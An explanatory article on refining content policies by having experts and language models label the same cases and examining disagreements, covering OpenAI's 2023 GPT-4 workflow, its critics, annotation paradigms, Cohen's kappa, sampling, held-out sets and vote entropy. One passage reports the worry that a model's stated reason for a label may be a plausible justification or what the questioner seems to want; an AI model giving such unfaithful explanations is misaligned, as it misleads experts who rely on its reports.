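# Refining content policies by examining cases where model and expert labels disagree

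## What the method does and where it came from

A content policy is a document that sets out which content a platform or an AI developer allows. It consists of rules, definitions, exceptions and examples, and each of these clauses can be edited separately. Labeling a case, such as a post or a request to a chatbot, means using the policy to classify it, usually as "violating" or "allowed" but sometimes under a more specific category. One way to find weak clauses is to have experts and a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, label the same cases without seeing each other's answers. The experts then read the cases on which the labels differ. Some of the differences come from an ambiguous or incomplete clause, which the experts rewrite.

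OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers*, which documents the company's moderation software, defines hate as content that voices or encourages hatred of people because of their race, ethnicity, nationality, caste, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. It classes hateful content about other groups, such as chess players, as harassment. A post calling all chess players vermin is therefore harassment, but one calling all refugees vermin is harder to label. Refugee status is not on the list, but nationality and ethnicity are, and the writer may well have one nationality in mind. This is a boundary case, meaning that a small change in the facts or in their interpretation changes the label.

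Clauses like that cause more trouble on a large platform than on one with a single moderator, because each moderator fills the gaps in their own way and whether a post stays up depends on who reviews it. According to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*, a 2024 article about a talk by Dave Willner, Facebook's former head of content policy, he and about a dozen colleagues were still deleting posts by hand in 2010, using a one-page checklist. The standards he then began drafting grew to hundreds of pages, and thousands of moderators, most employed by outside vendors, enforced them. In Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, the reporter recalled a lawsuit that accused YouTube of discriminating against LGBT creators, and wrote that part of the cause was that moderators in other countries had flagged anyone openly gay as "sexual" content.

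AI developers have a version of the same problem. They train models on the labels, so gaps in the labelling instructions can affect how the models behave. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in March 2023, models sometimes behaved badly even after safety training on prompts where the company had given its labellers underspecified instructions.

### The workflow OpenAI published in August 2023

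The best-known description of the method is OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation*, a blog post by Lilian Weng, Vik Goel and Andrea Vallone published on 15 August 2023. Once a policy guideline is written, policy experts pick a small number of examples and label them according to the policy. OpenAI called these labeled examples a golden set but did not specify how small the set could be.

GPT-4 then receives the policy and the same examples, without the experts' labels, and assigns its own. It must not see the experts' labels because it could simply copy them, and a match would then not show whether the policy's text leads a reader to that decision.

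In the third step, the experts review the discrepancies. They can ask GPT-4 for the reasoning behind a label, look for ambiguity in the definitions that might account for the discrepancy, and clarify the policy. GPT-4 then labels the set again under the new text, and the experts review any remaining discrepancies. These two steps repeat until the experts are satisfied with the policy. OpenAI offered no other stopping rule. The finished policy is then the basis for classifiers, which are programs that label content at scale. A smaller model can also be fine-tuned on GPT-4's labels to handle large volumes.

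The post included a worked example, which Search Engine Journal's *Can GPT-4 Reduce The Human Cost Of Content Moderation?* reproduced and described. An expert had labelled a case K3, the code for promoting non-violent harm in a policy on illicit behaviour, while GPT-4 had labelled it as not violating the policy. When the expert asked for an explanation, GPT-4's answer showed that it had not counted property theft as non-violent harm. Search Engine Journal treated this as a nuance that the model had missed. The wording of K3 could equally be at fault, since a new moderator might make the same mistake, and the obvious fix is to name theft in the clause.

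Only the policy document changes between rounds. The same article wrongly describes the process as retraining the AI until it interprets the guidelines reliably. Because the model needs no retraining, OpenAI could invite anyone with API access to try the process straight away.

OpenAI had outlined the idea five months earlier in the GPT-4 system card, which reported that the model had helped the company write unambiguous taxonomies, its term for content policies. GPT-4 classified test sets under a taxonomy, and staff examined the prompts it had labelled incorrectly to find gaps in the taxonomy that had led to the errors. The card also includes a sample policy on sexual content with three labels: N0 for non-sexual content, N1 for erotic content and N2 for content depicting acts that would generally be illegal in real life. The policy defines a "person" to include fictional beings that are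 humanoid and sapient, such as elves and Bigfoot, and an "animal" to include the pegasus and the jackalope. Clauses this specific were probably added after someone came across a case that needed them.

In the sample exchange on the same page, GPT-4 was asked whether a one-line text about a brother and sister belonged under N0 or N1. It answered N2, which was not one of the options, and when asked to explain, cited the clause that lists incest among the illegal acts. This kind of rationale is useful because it points to a particular sentence in the policy that an expert can check.

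OpenAI contrasted its approach with Constitutional AI, a training method from its competitor Anthropic that OpenAI described as relying mainly on a model's own internalised judgment of what is safe. The two approaches differ less than this suggests, because GPT-4 also had to interpret every word the policy left undefined, and it could do so only from its training. OpenAI's method depends on this, since it finds gaps in a policy where the model's interpretation differs from the experts'.

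### What OpenAI claimed and what it showed

OpenAI's main claim was that the system cut the cycle of developing and changing a policy from months to hours. Weng repeated this to Semafor, adding that the process did not require recruiting a large group of human moderators. In its post, OpenAI gave no timings, named no policy that had gone through the process, and did not say how many rounds or hours of expert work were involved. It isn't quite clear what took months before. OpenAI described the old cycle as writing a policy, having people label under it and gathering their feedback, while Just Security attributed the delay to retraining human moderators whenever a policy changes.

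The claim is partly plausible. A model can label a few hundred cases under a new draft in minutes, whereas a team of people needs a briefing and then days of work. But the experts still have to read the cases where the labels diverge and argue about what the clause should mean, and a model doesn't shorten that argument much. "Hours" is believable for one round of revision on a small golden set. OpenAI's word is the only evidence that hours are enough to take a whole policy from first draft to a text the company is willing to enforce.

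A bar chart in the post compared the quality of labels from GPT-4 and two groups of human moderators. Just Security reported that the categories included sexual content involving minors, threatening hate, self-harm and graphic violence. According to the caption, which McKay reproduced in *OpenAI Proposes Using GPT-4 for Content Moderation*, GPT-4 did about as well as moderators with light training (Pool B), and experienced, well-trained moderators (Pool A) did better than both. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* added that the well-trained group led in every area tested, often by a small margin. Semafor and VentureBeat both reported that GPT-4 outperformed the lightly trained moderators, although OpenAI had claimed only similar quality.

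None of this shows whether the refinement loop works. The chart compares GPT-4 with two groups of people, so it measures how good GPT-4 was as a moderator in 2023. To test the loop, OpenAI would have had to report how often GPT-4 and the experts agreed under the first draft of a policy and after the rewrite, preferably on cases nobody had read while rewriting. Neither the post nor any of the press accounts of its charts gives these figures. OpenAI published a procedure with an illustration, so evidence that the procedure improves policies has to come from other people's work.

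Critics at the time mostly objected to GPT-4 as a moderator, but several of their points also apply to the refinement loop. Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* doubted that GPT-4 would give the same answer twice, since language models generate text probabilistically and can produce different outputs from identical inputs. Some disagreements between model and expert labels may therefore disappear when the model is run again, and these don't indicate a fault in the policy. A team can check for this by repeating the labelling, so the objection is only a reason to select cases carefully.

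The other doubt in the Techdirt piece is more serious. An expert can ask GPT-4 why it chose a label, but nothing guarantees that the answer describes what produced the label. It may be a plausible justification, or what the questioner seems to want. The third step of the workflow relies on those answers. If the stated reason is wrong, the experts may clarify a clause that was fine and leave the real gap unfixed. They can partly guard against this by relabeling under the new wording and seeing whether the label changes, though it can change for reasons other than the one they had in mind.

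Techdirt also raised the problem of context. Malicious users often disguise abuse as well-meaning posts, and experienced moderators learn to recognize it. Refining the policy can't make up for information the model doesn't receive. If a decision depends on an account's history and the model sees only the post, adding a clause about account history won't help.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI proposes a new way to use GPT-4 for content moderation* was openly sceptical and focused on bias. Earlier automated tools had a poor record. A Penn State team found that common sentiment and toxicity models could flag posts about people with disabilities as more negative or toxic, and older versions of Perspective, Google's moderation tool, often failed to recognise hate speech containing reclaimed slurs. TechCrunch traced part of this to the people who label training data, whose judgments often differ with their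 background. OpenAI had conceded that its models might carry biases from training and asked for humans to keep monitoring and validating the output.

Because the method relies on disagreement between the experts and the model, it can only find a bias that one has and the other lacks. If both misread a dialect as aggressive, their labels match, no divergent case appears, and the policy clause stays unchanged. Agreement can therefore be high even when the policy is bad, or when the policy is good but both apply it badly.

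Another objection was about labour. OpenAI had presented the system as a relief for moderators who spend their days on disturbing material. VentureBeat pointed out the irony that workers in Kenya had labelled such material for OpenAI, employed through contractors at under two dollars an hour, according to Time magazine. This objection concerns the company's conduct more than the method, but the method still requires people to read disturbing material, because a golden set for a policy on self-harm has to contain cases about self-harm.

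Techdirt also passed on more favourable comments from the newsletter Platformer, including one from Alex Stamos of the Stanford Internet Observatory. His students had tested GPT-4 against their own models and Perspective, and found that it often outperformed them with only a little work on the prompt. Willner, who had until recently run trust and safety at OpenAI, thought GPT-4 was probably less accurate than he was but competitive with the median moderator in at least some categories. He knows the subject well but is hardly independent, since he is listed in the acknowledgments of OpenAI's post.

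OpenAI has since released an open-weight model for this kind of work, which anyone can download and run. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the model applies whatever written policy its user supplies and gives reasons for its decisions. The guide distinguishes it from safety models with a fixed definition of unsafe content, which can't be used to refine one's own policy. OpenAI's own moderation still includes human review, which its *Transparency & content moderation* lists, as of May 2026, alongside automated tools such as classifiers and reasoning models.

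### Older work, and whose view a label records

The idea of learning from disagreement between labellers is older than GPT-4. In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) observed that people who commission labels from crowdworkers, paid by the task over the internet, find it very hard to write complete guidelines even for concepts that look simple. The workers then read the concept differently and their labels conflict. The usual remedy was to screen workers or throw out poor work. Chang and colleagues argued that when the guideline is at fault, this punishes honest workers and discards what their different readings could have revealed about the concept. Their system, Revolt, used the conflicts to identify ambiguous concepts and sorted the items into groups with related meanings, so that the person who wanted the labels could decide afterwards how to label each group. In their experiments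 this produced high-quality labels with no guidelines written in advance. It cost more than ordinary crowd labelling, but someone who later wanted to define the concept differently could reuse the groups without collecting new data. OpenAI's loop instead starts from a written policy and looks for cases where it fails, using a model in place of the crowd.

Both approaches assume that somebody is entitled to decide where the line goes, which isn't true of all labelling. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguished two purposes for collecting labels. In prescriptive labelling, everyone applies the one view written in the guidelines, whatever they personally think of it. In descriptive labelling, people give their own views, as in a very detailed survey. The wording of the question can determine which kind of label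 is collected. "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" asks for a descriptive label, whereas "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" asks for a prescriptive one, provided that the criteria are written down for annotators to read.

Under prescriptive labelling, Röttger and colleagues call disagreement "a call to action", because either a labeller has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and someone can address either problem. Under descriptive labelling, a disagreement may be a real difference of belief, which is what the researcher wanted to record. For example, they cite a finding that people across eight countries differed strongly over how harmful sexually explicit language is, while people in every country considered support for mass murder very harmful. Rewriting the question about sexually explicit language until the countries agreed would destroy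 the finding.

This is why the loop makes sense only for prescriptive labels. Content policies are prescriptive documents, often very long ones (a whistleblower shared a 300-page set of Facebook guidelines in 2021), and a platform that enforces one wants its moderators to apply even the parts they dislike. But a team can slip into descriptive labelling without noticing. Suppose an expert finds a post repellent and marks it as violating, though no clause covers it. The model, working only from the policy text, marks it as allowed. The disagreement then reflects the gap between the expert's taste and the policy. It may still be worth discussing what the policy should cover, but someone with authority over the policy has to decide that, even if the definitions are made clearer.

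Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that prescription has limits. No guideline clearly covers every possible entry, so labellers will always have to use their own judgment on some, and choosing one view to encode can exclude minorities who had no part in the choice. They still see an advantage in writing the view down, because outsiders can then read it and object to it. Their experiment with hate speech also found that detailed guidelines can greatly increase agreement between people.

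### Measuring agreement with kappa

A team that repeats the loop needs to measure how closely the model and the experts agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which their labels match. Raw agreement is misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the other, because two labellers who mostly answer "allowed" will often match even if neither looked closely at the case. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

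Take an invented golden set of 200 cases, each with one expert label and one model label.

| | Model: violating | Model: allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: violating | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Expert: allowed | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The labels match on 40 + 130 = 170 cases, so raw agreement is 170/200, or 85%. For chance agreement, imagine that each side kept its overall proportions but dealt its labels out at random. The expert marks 25% of cases as violating and the model 30%, so both would say "violating" on 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of cases. Both would say "allowed" on 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5%. Chance agreement is the sum, 60%. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

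kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. A negative kappa means the two sides agree less often than expected by chance. For more than two labellers, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, a related measure with the same scale.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which can make a useless model look accurate. If the model had labeled all 200 cases "allowed", it would have matched the expert on 150 of them, a raw agreement of 75%. Chance agreement would also have been 75%, so kappa would have been 0.

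Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common violations are. If the same 30 cases diverge, 10 one way and 20 the other, but the two sides agree on only 5 violating cases and 165 allowed ones, raw agreement is still 85%. Chance agreement, however, rises to about 82%, and kappa falls to about 0.17. So if a team changes the mix of cases between rounds, kappa can rise or fall even though no clause has become better or worse. The team should publish the four counts along with kappa. The counts also show which way the disagreements run. In the table above, the model flagged 20 cases that the expert would have allowed and let through 10 that the expert would have removed, and kappa would be the same if those two numbers were swapped.

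## Building the set of cases that experts label

OpenAI advised policy experts to start from "a small number of examples" but did not say where to find them. The choice of examples matters because a faulty clause can't cause model and expert labels to disagree if none of the examples falls under it.

### Where to find cases

The simplest source is a random sample of what people post. Experts can use it to estimate rates for the whole platform, such as the share of posts that violate the policy or the share on which they and the model differ. But violations are rare. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 2.7% of them unsafe under its rules. At that rate, a random golden set of 200 posts would contain about five violations, so most clauses of a long policy would have none.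 The experts would have to label about 1,850 posts to collect 50 violations.

Teams therefore sample more heavily where violations are more likely. For *LionGuard*, a moderation tool for Singaporean English, Foo and Khoo (2024) found few unsafe comments in their forum data, so they took whole threads that discussed controversial topics or contained offensive words. *MythTriage* (2025), a study of myths about opioid addiction on YouTube, used GPT-4o to guess each video's label and then sampled evenly across the guessed labels. Majumdar and colleagues searched for posts that Bluesky had left alone but that closely resembled ones it had moderated, and judged 34.6% of them unsafe. Their method probably suits policy refinement best, because a post that looks like a violation but may well not be one is likely to fall near the boundary set by a policy clause.

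Raw percentages from an enriched sample do not describe the platform. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, was correct on 42% of the posts it flagged in Majumdar and colleagues' random sample and on 87% of those it flagged in their sample of already moderated posts, using the same policy text for both.

A team can correct for this if it knows how likely each post was to enter the sample. Suppose a model flags 5% of a platform's posts, and experts label 100 flagged posts and 100 unflagged ones. They find 60 violations in the first group and 2 in the second. The share in the sample is 62/200, or 31%, but the estimate for the platform weights each group by its real size:

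0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.030 + 0.019 = 4.9%

The correction works, but that estimate is uncertain because two unflagged posts account for almost two-fifths of it. Finding one more such post would raise it by about a percentage point.

This kind of correction isn't possible for cases picked by hand. Foo and Khoo chose 200 texts for expert labelling because they looked especially hard, and 71.5% of them were unsafe, compared with about 6% of the 138,000 comments that they labelled automatically. The 200 texts are good for comparing models on difficult material, but a model's score on them is weak evidence of its accuracy on everyday content.

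Enrichment can also miss violations. A word list misses insults that use none of its words, and a model used to find likely violations will mostly miss the ones it can't detect, which may be the cases where its labels and the experts' would differ. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) describe a search method that doesn't depend on guessing which images violate the policy. They train a classifier to predict, from a numerical summary of an image's content, whether the image is already in the golden set. Images with low scores are unlike those the experts have labelled, so they go to the experts next. The team tracks progress by dividing images into 256 clusters and counting how many contain at least one image from the golden set. For refining a policy, I would also count the cases under each clause, because a set can cover every kind of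 image and still leave an exception in the policy untested.

Experts can also write cases themselves. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe combining real questions from forums and social media, questions that experts wrote to probe edge cases, and synthetic questions to fill gaps. They did this at Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges of AI output. Written cases let a team change one fact at a time. An expert might take the post that calls all refugees vermin and write versions about Syrian refugees, asylum seekers and expats. If two versions get different labels, the experts know which word caused the change. Such cases can't show how often a problem occurs, since the writer decided how many to write, and they mostly test gaps that somebody already suspected. Goldfarb and colleagues also warn that a set of only polished expert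 questions misses failures that messy real ones expose.

A useful golden set will usually mix all three kinds. The team should record where each case came from and report results by source, because a single agreement figure for the whole set applies only to that particular mix of cases.

### Labelling each case twice

At least two experts should label every case, preferably not the people who wrote the policy. Policy writers remember what they meant a clause to cover and may not notice that the text leaves it out. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a similar problem with a codebook, the social scientist's equivalent of a policy. Coders used it to sort statements about European Council summits by whether the speaker claims credit or shifts blame. The original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, of 0.78 after several rounds of training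 and revision. Independent coders applying the released codebook reached about 0.43. Tai and Li suggest that the original team relied on conventions missing from the codebook. A model, like the independent coders, has only the written text to work from.

The two experts work on separate sheets. For each case they record a label, the clause they relied on and a short rationale. They also need a way to mark a case as undecidable without more context. Recording the clause can reveal that the experts read the policy differently even when their labels match. For example, both may mark the refugee post as violating, one under hate and the other under harassment.

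Giving experts draft labels to correct saves time but can bias their judgments toward the drafts. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026), a study of people seeking legal help from chatbots, had two reviewers check 200 conversations this way. They agreed fully on 186, but the study notes that the existing labels may have anchored them. Anchoring is a bigger problem in policy refinement because, if the drafts come from the model under comparison, experts will approve some labels they would otherwise have disputed, and those disagreements will not be recorded.

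Once both sheets are complete, the experts discuss the cases they disagree on, and a third person decides any that remain unresolved. At Forum AI, that person is a senior expert. If reasonable experts disagree deeply, a larger group discusses the case and takes a majority vote if it can't agree. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that settling on one label hides ambiguity that may be meaningful, since a narrow vote and a unanimous one produce the same final label.

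For that reason, the team should keep the labels annotators gave before any discussion. Majumdar and colleagues' two annotators, for instance, first disagreed on 31 of the random posts and then settled 21 of them by discussion, but nobody could learn this from the final labels alone. Each early disagreement may point to an ambiguous policy clause before anyone has run a model. Tian and colleagues treat a low kappa between labellers as a sign that the policy is ambiguous or the labellers were poorly trained. They suspect a shared misreading of the policy when labellers agree with one another but not with the golden set.

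The first labels are also the baseline for judging the model. If two experts match on 85% of cases, nobody should expect a model to match either of them on 95%. Using the final labels instead would make the comparison unfair. Suppose two experts match on 170 of 200 cases, and a model also matches each expert on 170, so it is as close to either expert as they are to each other. A third person then settles the 30 disputed cases, siding with each expert half the time. Each expert's first labels now match the final ones on 170 + 15 = 185 cases, or 92.5%.

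With only two possible labels, the model matches exactly one expert on each of the 30 disputed cases, which accounts for 30 of its 340 matches with the two experts. The other 310 come from the 170 undisputed cases, so it matched both experts on 155 of them. Adding about half of the disputed cases gives roughly 170 matches with the final labels, or 85%. The model looks clearly worse than either expert, but only because the experts' own labels went into the final ones.

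Goldfarb and colleagues measured agreement between experts before adjudication, which is the right baseline, but their test results don't allow a full comparison with the automated judge because the two scores measure different things. On classifying news sources by type, the experts had an alpha, which measures their agreement with each other, of 0.83. The judge had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.81 against the adjudicated labels.

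### Holding some cases back

When a team adds an example to the policy to settle a case where the model and experts disagree, the model will probably then label that case correctly. The example may not help with any other case, so this result doesn't show that the clause is clearer. To guard against this, teams usually split the golden set at random into a refinement set and a held-out set before anyone compares model labels with expert labels. The experts read disagreements only in the refinement set and keep the held-out set for testing the rewritten clause.

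*Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (2023) set out this division for instructions given to language models. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, applied it to 27 labelling tasks from published social science. For each task, they used 250 cases to refine the instructions and another 1,000 for the final test. They warn that the instructions may fit the 250 cases too closely, and that people may need to relabel cases after a fundamental change. Tai and Li were stricter in that they used only the refinement cases to decide which clauses to revise and in what order, and did not change the plan or the wording in response to held-out results.

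Pinterest's practice is looser, since its engineers repeatedly revise a prompt and test it on the same golden-set cases. Picking the best of many prompts this way favours one that happens to suit those cases, so the chosen prompt's score will tend to be too high. Tian and colleagues partly guard against this by also testing the model on cases newly added to the set.

Closely related cases should stay on the same side of the split. Foo and Khoo kept comments from the same thread together when they divided their training data, and the variants of the refugee post should be kept together too. Otherwise the experts could write a clause to fit one version and then test it on a nearly identical one. It also helps if the people who label the held-out cases don't edit the policy, because they have to read those cases to label them.

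### How many cases are enough

The uncertainty in an agreement figure from a sample depends mainly on the number of cases. For a proportion p measured on n randomly sampled cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 170 matches in 200 cases, that is √(0.85 × 0.15/200), or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly 1.96 standard errors each way, from 80% to 90%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1, runs from about 79% to 89%.

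With 50 cases and the same rate of agreement, the Wilson interval runs from about 73% to 92%, which is roughly twice as wide. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many cases.

These intervals describe the whole set, but a team usually wants to know about one clause. If only ten cases fall under the clause and the model matches the experts on eight, the interval runs from about 49% to 94%, which rules out very little. Rare labels cause the same problem. Few of the roughly 150 sources in Goldfarb and colleagues' test set came from state-controlled outlets. The experts' agreement on that label was 0.69, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.83, so the true agreement could be above or below the company's minimum of 0.67.

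The refinement set is meant to expose faults in the policy. If an ambiguity affects 2% of cases, a random sample of 50 has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance. One example may be enough to reveal a fault, but measuring whether a rewrite fixed it takes many more, which is a good reason to make the held-out set larger. Tai and Li used 573 refinement cases and 1,045 held-out cases for one codebook, and 172 and 321 for the other. They drew 50 held-out cases per category where they could, then added a second batch for precision.

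In practice, expert time limits how many cases a team can label. The experts in *MythTriage* took about three minutes per video. At that pace, labeling 200 cases would take each expert ten hours, not counting discussion. Even one round of OpenAI's loop therefore takes more than an afternoon if the team has to build its golden set first.

### Expert labels contain mistakes

Experts sometimes mislabel cases even when they work carefully. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) reports the best check of this, using 50,000 comments labelled by Google's policy raters. The raters had found 10,000 violations of each of four policies, on hate speech, violent extremism, harassment and election misinformation, and had judged the remaining 10,000 comments acceptable. The researchers drew 100 comments at random from each of the five groups.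 Two researchers independently labelled all 500 using Google's public policy text, and a third helped resolve disagreements. The researchers could also label a comment "missing context".

| Raters' original label | Researchers disagreed | Missing context | Researchers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 8% | 15% | 77% |
| Hate speech | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| Harassment | 2% | 7% | 91% |
| Election misinformation | 2% | 0% | 98% |
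| Violent extremism | 0% | 4% | 96% |

So up to 2% of the flagged comments in each group may not have violated the policy, and about 8% of the cleared comments may have violated it. Because each group had only 100 comments, the 95% interval for the 8% figure runs from about 4% to 15%.

Some of these disagreements may be the researchers' mistakes. They had no training as policy raters, and they saw each comment alone, whereas the raters could see the page and the surrounding conversation. One comment urged someone to shoot a "dirtbag horse", which could be a threat or a remark about a video game. The researchers also noted that many cleared comments were offensive but not necessarily violations, and trained raters make that distinction every day. Thomas and colleagues therefore kept the original labels as the standard for their experiments. That choice is defensible, but the check still shows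 that a rater's label is open to question.

Wrong expert labels make correct model labels look like errors. If the researchers were right about every comment they disputed, a perfect model would flag the 8% of cleared comments that were really violations, and each flag would count as a false alarm. The model would also seem to miss the few comments that the raters had wrongly flagged. Thomas and colleagues calculated that such a model could score at most 92% on precision (the share of its flags that the raters' labels confirm) and 98–100% on recall (the share of the comments flagged by raters that it also flags).

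Expert errors can account for a large share of divergent cases. In the invented golden set used earlier to explain kappa, the expert marked 150 cases as allowed and the model flagged 20 of them. If 8% of the expert's "allowed" labels were wrong, 12 cases would be mislabeled. If the model flagged all 12, then 12 of its 20 apparent false alarms would be the expert's mistakes. A team that took every divergent case as evidence against the policy would then rewrite clauses that were already clear.

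Experts should correct their labeling mistakes when they find them, but correcting only the cases where they disagree with the model introduces bias. When there are two possible labels, each of these corrections turns a disagreement into an agreement, so measured agreement can only rise. Mistakes that the expert and the model share remain uncorrected. To catch them, someone also has to recheck a random sample of the cases where the labels match, without seeing the earlier labels.

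## Labelling with a model and selecting the disagreements to read

Once the experts have labelled the golden set and set aside the held-out cases, a language model labels the refinement set. Each case should go to the model in a separate request, because in a shared conversation its answer on one case can influence its answer on the next.

### Setting up the labelling run

The prompt contains the policy, the case and the labels the model may choose from. The policy has to be the exact text the experts used, or a disagreement may only show that the two texts differ. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) faced this problem in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, which compared automated judges with human raters on nine collections of rated texts. On seven of the nine, the judges read rubrics written by the researchers, while the raters had followed each collection's original instructions. On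 six of those seven, all the language-model judges gave lower ratings on average than the raters did. Unwritten rating conventions could explain the gap.

If the experts could mark a case as undecidable without more context, the model needs that option too. Otherwise it will guess, and some of the guesses will look like disagreements about the policy. Rao and Callison-Burch gave their language-model judges such an option and shuffled the order of the options for each item, because an option's position in the list can affect a model's choice. They also reached the same main conclusions whether they presented a rubric one criterion per request or all at once. For a content policy, it is safer to include the whole text in each request, because an exception in one clause may cancel a ban in another.

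Expert labels can reach the model by accident. A moderator's note may still be attached to a post, or the case numbers may follow the order of severity. The policy may also quote a case from the golden set as an example, and the team should leave that case out of the comparison. Follow-up questions can also reveal the expert's label. In OpenAI's workflow, experts ask for GPT-4's reasoning after finding a discrepancy, but a question such as "why didn't you flag this?" implies that someone else would have. Asking for a rationale on every case during the labelling run avoids this hint.

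The model should also quote the clause it relied on. A short program can check that the quote appears in the policy, and the team can compare it with the clause the expert recorded. Without a clause, the team can't tell which part of a long policy the model and the expert disagree about. This limits the use of cheaper classifiers that return only a probability for each label. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, language-model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as two such classifiers and were often no more accurate. A classifier could screen a large pool for likely disagreements, but the team would still have to run a language model on the selected cases to get the clauses.

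The team should save the prompt, the settings, the date and the exact version of the model. Vendors sometimes update the model behind a general name, so a label could change between rounds because of the update rather than the policy's new wording.

### Repeating the run

A single run can't distinguish a stable reading of the policy from random variation. Suppose the model gives the expert's label 80% of the time on each of 100 cases. In one run, about 20 cases diverge. If the team then reruns only those 20 without changing the policy, about 16 will match the expert, and the disagreements will seem to have been fixed. If the team also reran the other 80, about 16 of them would now diverge.

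To avoid this, the model can label every case five times with the same prompt. If it is equally likely to give either of two labels, the chance of five identical answers is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%. Five runs are less reliable at detecting smaller amounts of inconsistency, since a model that gives one of the two labels 80% of the time will return five identical answers about a third of the time (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.33). Extra runs are therefore worthwhile for any case that might lead to a rewrite.

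Rao and Callison-Burch sent only a random 10% of their items to the model again, to get a baseline for how much its labels vary between runs. This is enough to estimate how many disagreements are random, but not to identify which ones.

Many teams set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. The model then picks its most probable answer each time, so repeated runs are nearly identical. This makes the results easier to reproduce but hides uncertainty, because a model that favours a label 51 to 49 returns the same answer as one that favours it 99 to 1. At temperature zero, changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the labels, and seeing whether the answer changes is more informative than repeating the same prompt.

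### Model against expert

The most direct way to find cases is to compare model labels with expert labels. Only this comparison can show that the policy text leads a reader to a decision the experts reject, because the other methods involve no human decision until someone reads the selected cases. However, it covers only the cases that experts have already labelled, which may number a few hundred.

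The best cases to read first are those where two experts independently agreed on a label and the model consistently gave a different label from theirs, the same one on every run. Neither random variation nor a slip by one expert is likely to explain these disagreements. Cases where the model's label changed between runs belong in a separate list. One such case means little, but if the model cites the same clause in most of them, the clause's wording may support two readings.

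### Several models against each other

A platform has far more unlabelled posts than its experts can label. Several models can label thousands of them under the same policy, and the experts can then read only the posts where the models' labels differ. To rank these posts, the team needs a measure of how much the labels for each post disagree.

One such measure is vote entropy, which Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, used to reduce the cost of labelling training data. Their committee consisted of several versions of one program for tagging parts of speech, and people labelled only the examples on which the versions disagreed. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, applied the measure to six language models labelling transcripts of tutoring sessions. Their version of the formula is

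D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

where p is the share of models that chose a given label, the sum runs over every label with at least one vote, and n is the number of models. D is 0 when all the models choose the same label and 1 when each chooses a different one.

Suppose three of six models label a post as hate, two as harassment and one as allowed. The shares are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, so the terms of the sum are 0.500, 0.528 and 0.431, which add up to 1.459. Dividing by log₂ 6 (2.585) gives a score of about 0.56. If the models split 3–3 between two labels, the sum is 1 and the score is about 0.39.

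This causes a problem when the policy has only two labels. An even split is then the greatest possible disagreement, but it scores only 0.39, so a team that reads only posts scoring above 0.5 would read none. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of labels fixes this, because log₂ 2 is 1 and an even split then scores 1.

| Split of six models between two labels | Divided by log₂ 6 (models) | Divided by log₂ 2 (labels) |
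|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–1 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 4–2 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 3–3 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

*Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora*, an earlier paper on the same kind of committee, divided by the logarithm of the number of members. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan used the logarithm of the number of members or the number of labels, whichever was smaller, so that the scale always runs from 0 to 1. He and colleagues had 30 labels and six models, so their divisor was the right one for their task. The choice doesn't affect the ranking of cases within one policy, so it matters only when a team sets a threshold or compares policies with different numbers of labels.

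Vote entropy also ignores any order among the labels. Under OpenAI's sample policy on sexual content, a 3–3 split between non-sexual and erotic scores the same as a 3–3 split between non-sexual and illegal, though the second is a much bigger disagreement. If the labels have an order, the team can number them and use the standard deviation of the votes instead.

The scores can also show which labels the models tend to choose on contested cases. For each label, He and colleagues averaged the scores of the cases where it received votes, weighting each case by the number of votes the label received on it. Suppose "harassment" gets three votes on a case that scores 1.00, six on a case that scores 0 and one on a case that scores 0.65. Its average is (3 × 1.00 + 6 × 0 + 1 × 0.65)/10, or about 0.37. The team can start with the clauses that define the labels with the highest averages.

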